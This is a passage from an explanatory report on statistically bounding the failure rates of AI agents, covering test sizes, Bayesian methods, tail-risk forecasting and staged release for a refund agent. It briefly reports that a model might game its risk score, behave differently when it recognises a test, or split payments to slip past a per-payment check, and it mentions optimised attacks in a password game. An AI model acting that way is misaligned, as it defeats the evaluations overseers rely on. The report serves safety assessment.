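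A failure limit that sounds strict can still allow many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure probability by the expected number of queries. At a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 failures daily. To show that the service averages less than one failure a day, developers would need to run about 3 million test tasks without a failure. To show less than one a year, they would need 1.1 billion, which equals three years of the service's entire traffic. As a rule of thumb, the test has to cover three times as many tasks as the service handles in the period in which one failure would be acceptable.

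### Failures and related tasks in the test

A good agent can easily fail a test that allows no failures. The table shows three tests and the chance that each of two agents with failure rates within 1 in 1,000 would pass them. Passing any one of the tests supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that an agent's failure rate is within that limit.

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing at 0.5 failures per 1,000 | Chance of passing at 0.1 failures per 1,000 |
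| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% | over 99% |

The developers have to choose the test in advance. If they planned for 2,995 tasks without a failure and one failed, they could claim only a failure rate below about 1.6 per 1,000. If they were allowed to continue to 4,740 tasks after one failure and use the second row, an agent that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 tasks would pass 7.6% of the time overall instead of 5%.

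Repairing the agent and starting a new count is riskier. Even if the repairs left the failure rate at 1 in 1,000, the developers would have a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts. They should therefore report the failed attempts along with the successful one.

Related tasks also weaken the claim. Suppose developers have 300 scenarios, each with its own customer and order, and run each one ten times without a failure. If the scenario alone decides whether the agent fails, they have 300 independent tests, not 3,000, and the limit is 10 per 1,000. If half of the variation in outcomes comes from the scenario, and the scenarios' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible distribution between 0 and 1), ten runs of a scenario count as about three independent tests, and the limit is 3.4 per 1,000.

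*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* cites a report from Anthropic that corrects standard errors for related test items. That correction doesn't help after a test with no failures, because the estimated standard error is zero. Using as many different scenarios as possible is safer. If the developers want independent results, they should also clear the agent's memory between tasks, but they will then need separate tests for failures that build up through its notes on customers.

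### The limits of testing

In the early 1990s, engineers were debating whether anyone could show that software met requirements such as fewer than 10^(−9) catastrophic failures per hour of flight. A limit that low can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.

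Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether a reliability growth model could shorten the wait. They extrapolated the failure rate trends of six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. Even if that trend continued exactly, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. For the other programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

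Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what an observer believes before the test. They used a gamma distribution with constants *a* and *b* for the failure rate. After *x* failures during an exposure *t*₀, the probability of no failure during a further exposure *t* is

((*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^(*a* + *x*)

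An observer with no prior knowledge can set *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which reduces the formula to *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) after a test with no failures. If the refund agent completes 2,995 test tasks without a failure, it has a 50% chance of completing another 2,995 without one, but only a 0.3% chance of completing a million. If it had failed once during the test, its chance of completing another 2,995 without a failure would be 25%.

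Testing with repairs also has diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, the estimated mean time to failure of a command and control system rose 3.7-fold between its 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

These limits are less severe for many agents than for aircraft. Flight software may receive ten inputs every second, and testers can't do much to speed that up. The refund agent's developers can run thousands of simulated conversations in parallel. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases. Their million-year test takes 1.3 years if the system receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second. But they warned that checking whether each answer is correct may take longer than producing it.

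In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the oracle and the test equipment had become more important. That warning fits agents well, because a company might be able to afford 3 million simulated refund tasks, but obtaining 3 million trustworthy judgements is much harder. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having proposed a fixed numerical limit for all software.

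Even a small doubt about the oracle can limit how low a failure rate testing can support. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle misses a kind of failure affecting 1% of tasks, the expected failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, no matter how many tasks pass. Such doubts are realistic, as Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming very low accident probabilities "are so often wrong".

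Littlewood and Strigini criticised aviation authorities for requiring a very low failure probability but accepting good development practice as evidence, because good practice does not show that the software achieves that probability. British nuclear guidelines instead assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed a safer plant had to add separate protection.

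### A limit from the number of faults

Results from failure-free testing don't apply to a version that failed and was repaired several times during testing. For conventional software, the *N*/(e*t*) ceiling from the section on defect counts can be used instead. It comes from *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002), which restates and extends their earlier result.

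After *t* tasks, the worst case is a fault that causes a failure once in *t* tasks. With 50 faults and 10,000 tasks, the ceiling is

50/(2.718 × 10,000) = 0.0018

failures per task, or 1.8 per 1,000. The calculation uses the number of faults at the start but ignores how many failures the testers saw.

The ceiling limits an average, so a given program can exceed it by chance. If all 50 faults had the worst-case rate of 1 in 10,000, about 18 would remain on average, but there would be roughly a 2% chance that more than 25 remained, and the failure rate would then be above 2.5 per 1,000. Real faults are unlikely to all have the worst-case rate. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* derives a less pessimistic limit by assuming that the rates follow a log-normal distribution.

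Several of the assumptions behind this ceiling don't hold for agents. Nobody can count the faults in a language model, and if its failures are diffuse, *N* and the ceiling are both unbounded. A repair to the prompt or the model can change the rates of other faults, as can a change in what customers ask for. Developers may also need to see an intermittent failure several times before they find its cause.

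Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling can be adjusted for slow diagnosis. If a fault causes *d* failures, on average, before programmers remove it, the ceiling becomes *Nd*/(e*t*). With *d* = 3, the ceiling in the example rises to 5.5 per 1,000. There is no similar correction for the other problems, so the ceiling is reasonable only for the agent's scaffold, and only while its developers repair it with ordinary code fixes.

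The theory is more helpful for a component so simple that it may have no faults. If developers are 90% sure that a small payment check is correct, and confident that it has at most one fault, the expected number of faults is 0.1. The chance that the check ever fails is then at most 10%. After a test with no failures, the chance that it runs without failure for a further period 100 times as long is at least 90%. For the observer with no prior knowledge, that chance is 1%.

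### Starting from a justified belief

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor needs to state only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some goal ε, rather than a full prior. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

To claim a rate below *p* after a clean test, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*, since a system only slightly worse than the claim is the hardest to detect. Bayes' theorem gives the resulting confidence:

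*c* = θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

When the rates are small, the number of clean tests required is approximately

*n* = ln[*c*(1 − θ)/((1 − *c*)θ)] / (*p* − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the goal was a car 100 times safer. The table shows how far the car must drive without a death to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The last column applies the same formula to the refund agent, with a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks and a claim of 1 in 1,000.

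| Starting point | Miles without a death | Refund tasks without a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% sure of meeting the goal | 69 million | 830 |
| Classical method, no prior | 275 million | 2,995 |
| 10% sure of meeting the goal | 476 million | 5,710 |

The conservative method requires as much testing as the classical one when the assessor is about 50% sure beforehand that the system meets the goal. Strong prior confidence cuts the testing to about a quarter of that amount, and weak confidence nearly doubles it. The conservative method can never support a claimed failure rate at or below the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to expect anything better than the goal.

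The theorem also covers tests with failures, which can greatly increase the required mileage. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10^(−15) per mile, because of events such as tyre failures. Under their formula, a single death would raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the least favourable prior then puts the 90% probability on almost perfect cars, which would hardly ever have caused the death. The classical method would require only about 435 million miles. An assessor with good reason to think that the car isn't almost perfect could say so and get a less extreme answer.

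An initial confidence of 90% needs evidence from outside the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a safety system separate from the car's trained models, such as one that stops the car. Because such a system can be relatively simple, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. In the longer version of their study, they add that the initial confidence should reflect how often similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults.

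The refund agent's payment tool could include such a check. Before the tool sends money, ordinary code would confirm that the order exists, that the customer has not already received a refund for the item, and that the amount does not exceed the price paid. Programmers could review every line and test every boundary case. This would justify strong confidence that the agent won't pay twice or overpay, even if the model's output calls for it.

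The check gives no such confidence about refunds that the model wrongly refuses or grants to someone who has damaged the item. Promises are also difficult to check, because the developers would probably need another language model to detect them in the agent's messages. They could have the code send the confirmation itself after the payment appears in the ledger, but the model might still make promises in its own words. It makes sense to state separate limits for overpayments and other failures, since the evidence for them is so different.

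Even a verified check might not be equally effective with every model. Zhao and colleagues note that a safety system's success depends on the situations that the trained components put it in. A new model might, for instance, split one excessive refund into several smaller ones. Checking each payment alone would not stop this, so the check would have to cover the total paid for each order.

A team's track record is weaker evidence. If *n* similar products have all met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who began with no opinion should give the next one a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of doing so. Five successful agents would justify about 86% confidence that the sixth will meet its target. This assumes that the sixth is just like the others, which is doubtful if it uses a new model, and that the developers know that the first five met their targets.

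### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures treats all successes alike, although some may have come close to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to account for this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each request, they estimate the probability that the model would produce a particular bad output, even if it didn't do so in the test. They then extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a small sample to the riskiest in a much larger one.

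If *p* is the probability of the bad output for a request, its score is ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with the risk. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores approximately follow a straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 refund requests have at least a 0.0045% chance of making the agent pay a fraudulent claim (−ln *p* = 10), and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 0.67% chance (−ln *p* = 5). The line then predicts an 8% chance for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 (−ln *p* = 2.5) and 29% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000 (−ln *p* = 1.25). Before any test request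 has cheated the agent, the developers could learn that some customers probably will.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability. Across all their settings, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

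A tenfold error is large when deciding whether to claim 1 failure in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The agent's failure rate is an average over all requests, so the worst request's probability doesn't measure it. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad output in the whole deployment, and with 1,000 test requests the typical error was a factor of about 20. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other harmful answers. A smaller experiment sampled full answers, and in three-quarters of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst request's probability would exceed 50%.

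The method assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as requests in deployment, and even then it can miss rare kinds of request. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

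They demonstrate one cause with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to ordinary prompts did not account for the attacks. The refund agent's developers would have the same problem if a rare form of fraud were missing from their sample, and fitting a better curve would not solve it.

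Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. This cut the average squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold in the password game. A version of the training meant to change the model as little as possible cut the error on toxic messages by a factor of 3.2. They caution that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so developers should check it with measurements not used in training. This training also produces a new version of the model, which needs its own clean test.

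All such forecasts need accurate probabilities for individual requests, and these are expensive to obtain by repeated sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the cost. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful outputs become more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful output by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If 100 of 500 altered responses are harmful, and each was 2,000 times as likely from the altered model, the estimate for the original is

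(100/500)/2,000 = 0.0001

They needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as direct testing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unaltered and periodically shifts sampling effort towards unfinished responses that seem most likely to end in the rare failure.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others. They used 30% of a set of reworded questions to predict the worst-case risk in the remaining 70%, and the predictions were accurate. That test was fairly easy, because they split the set at random and nearly every original question had versions in both parts.

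The tests covered only single responses, not whole conversations like the refund agent's. Altering a model in this way also requires access to its weights, which companies often do not provide. For now, tail extrapolation is more useful for finding risks that deserve further testing than for setting an upper limit on an agent's failure rate.

### What the refund agent's developers can claim

In the earlier example, both growth curves put the agent's failure rate at about 1.84 per 1,000 after 20,000 test tasks. At that rate, the agent would have a 0.4% chance of completing 2,995 tasks without a failure, so it isn't yet worth freezing it to test for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

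The developers can also use the growth curves to decide when to run the frozen test, which allows ten failures in about 16,960 tasks. At 0.5 failures per 1,000 tasks, the agent would have a 77% chance of passing. Goel-Okumoto predicts that it will reach this rate after 46,000 test tasks in total, and Musa-Okumoto after 105,000. If the developers trust Goel-Okumoto and it is wrong, the actual rate at 46,000 tasks may still be about 1 per 1,000. The agent would then be expected to fail about 17 tasks in the frozen test and would probably not pass. The bad forecast would waste time and money but would be unlikely to lead to a false claim, because the test does not depend on the forecast.

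If the agent passes, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks like those in the test. They can't use their earlier limit of 0.61 per 1,000 to lower this one, because it was based on 33 faults in the scaffold and leaves out the model's mistakes. A verified payment check could support a much lower limit on overpayments. Tail extrapolation might reveal a kind of fraud to investigate, but if it reveals none, the developers still can't claim a lower limit.

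### Staged release

Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could have less demanding requirements when they first enter service. Whether to accept the extra risk would then be an open social and political decision, instead of one hidden behind overconfident technical claims. The shop could start the refund agent with a limited number of customers and add more as evidence accumulates.

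Suppose the agent has passed its test with eight failures in 16,960 tasks, and the shop will tolerate ten wrong refunds in the first stage. At the claimed limit of 1 failure per 1,000 tasks, the shop can give the agent 10,000 real tasks. If the agent fails five of them, the combined record is 13 failures in 26,960 tasks, which supports a limit of 0.77 per 1,000. With the same tolerance of ten wrong refunds, the next stage could then include about 13,000 tasks.

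Real tasks avoid some weaknesses of simulated ones, including the risk that the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. But the shop has to choose the customers at random, because results from the easiest requests will not apply to the rest. The developers also have to leave the agent unchanged if they want to combine the counts.

Someone has to look for failures during each stage. Customers who receive too little will probably complain, but those who receive too much may not, so the shop should check a random sample of payments against its refund policy and wait for the results before expanding. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest risk scores in live use, which could show that the agent is close to a serious failure before one occurs.

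A staged release works best for failures that the shop could survive. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a stage of 10,000 tasks. If one such failure could be a payment that bankrupts the shop, the developers should put a hard limit on payments in ordinary code before the first customer uses the agent.
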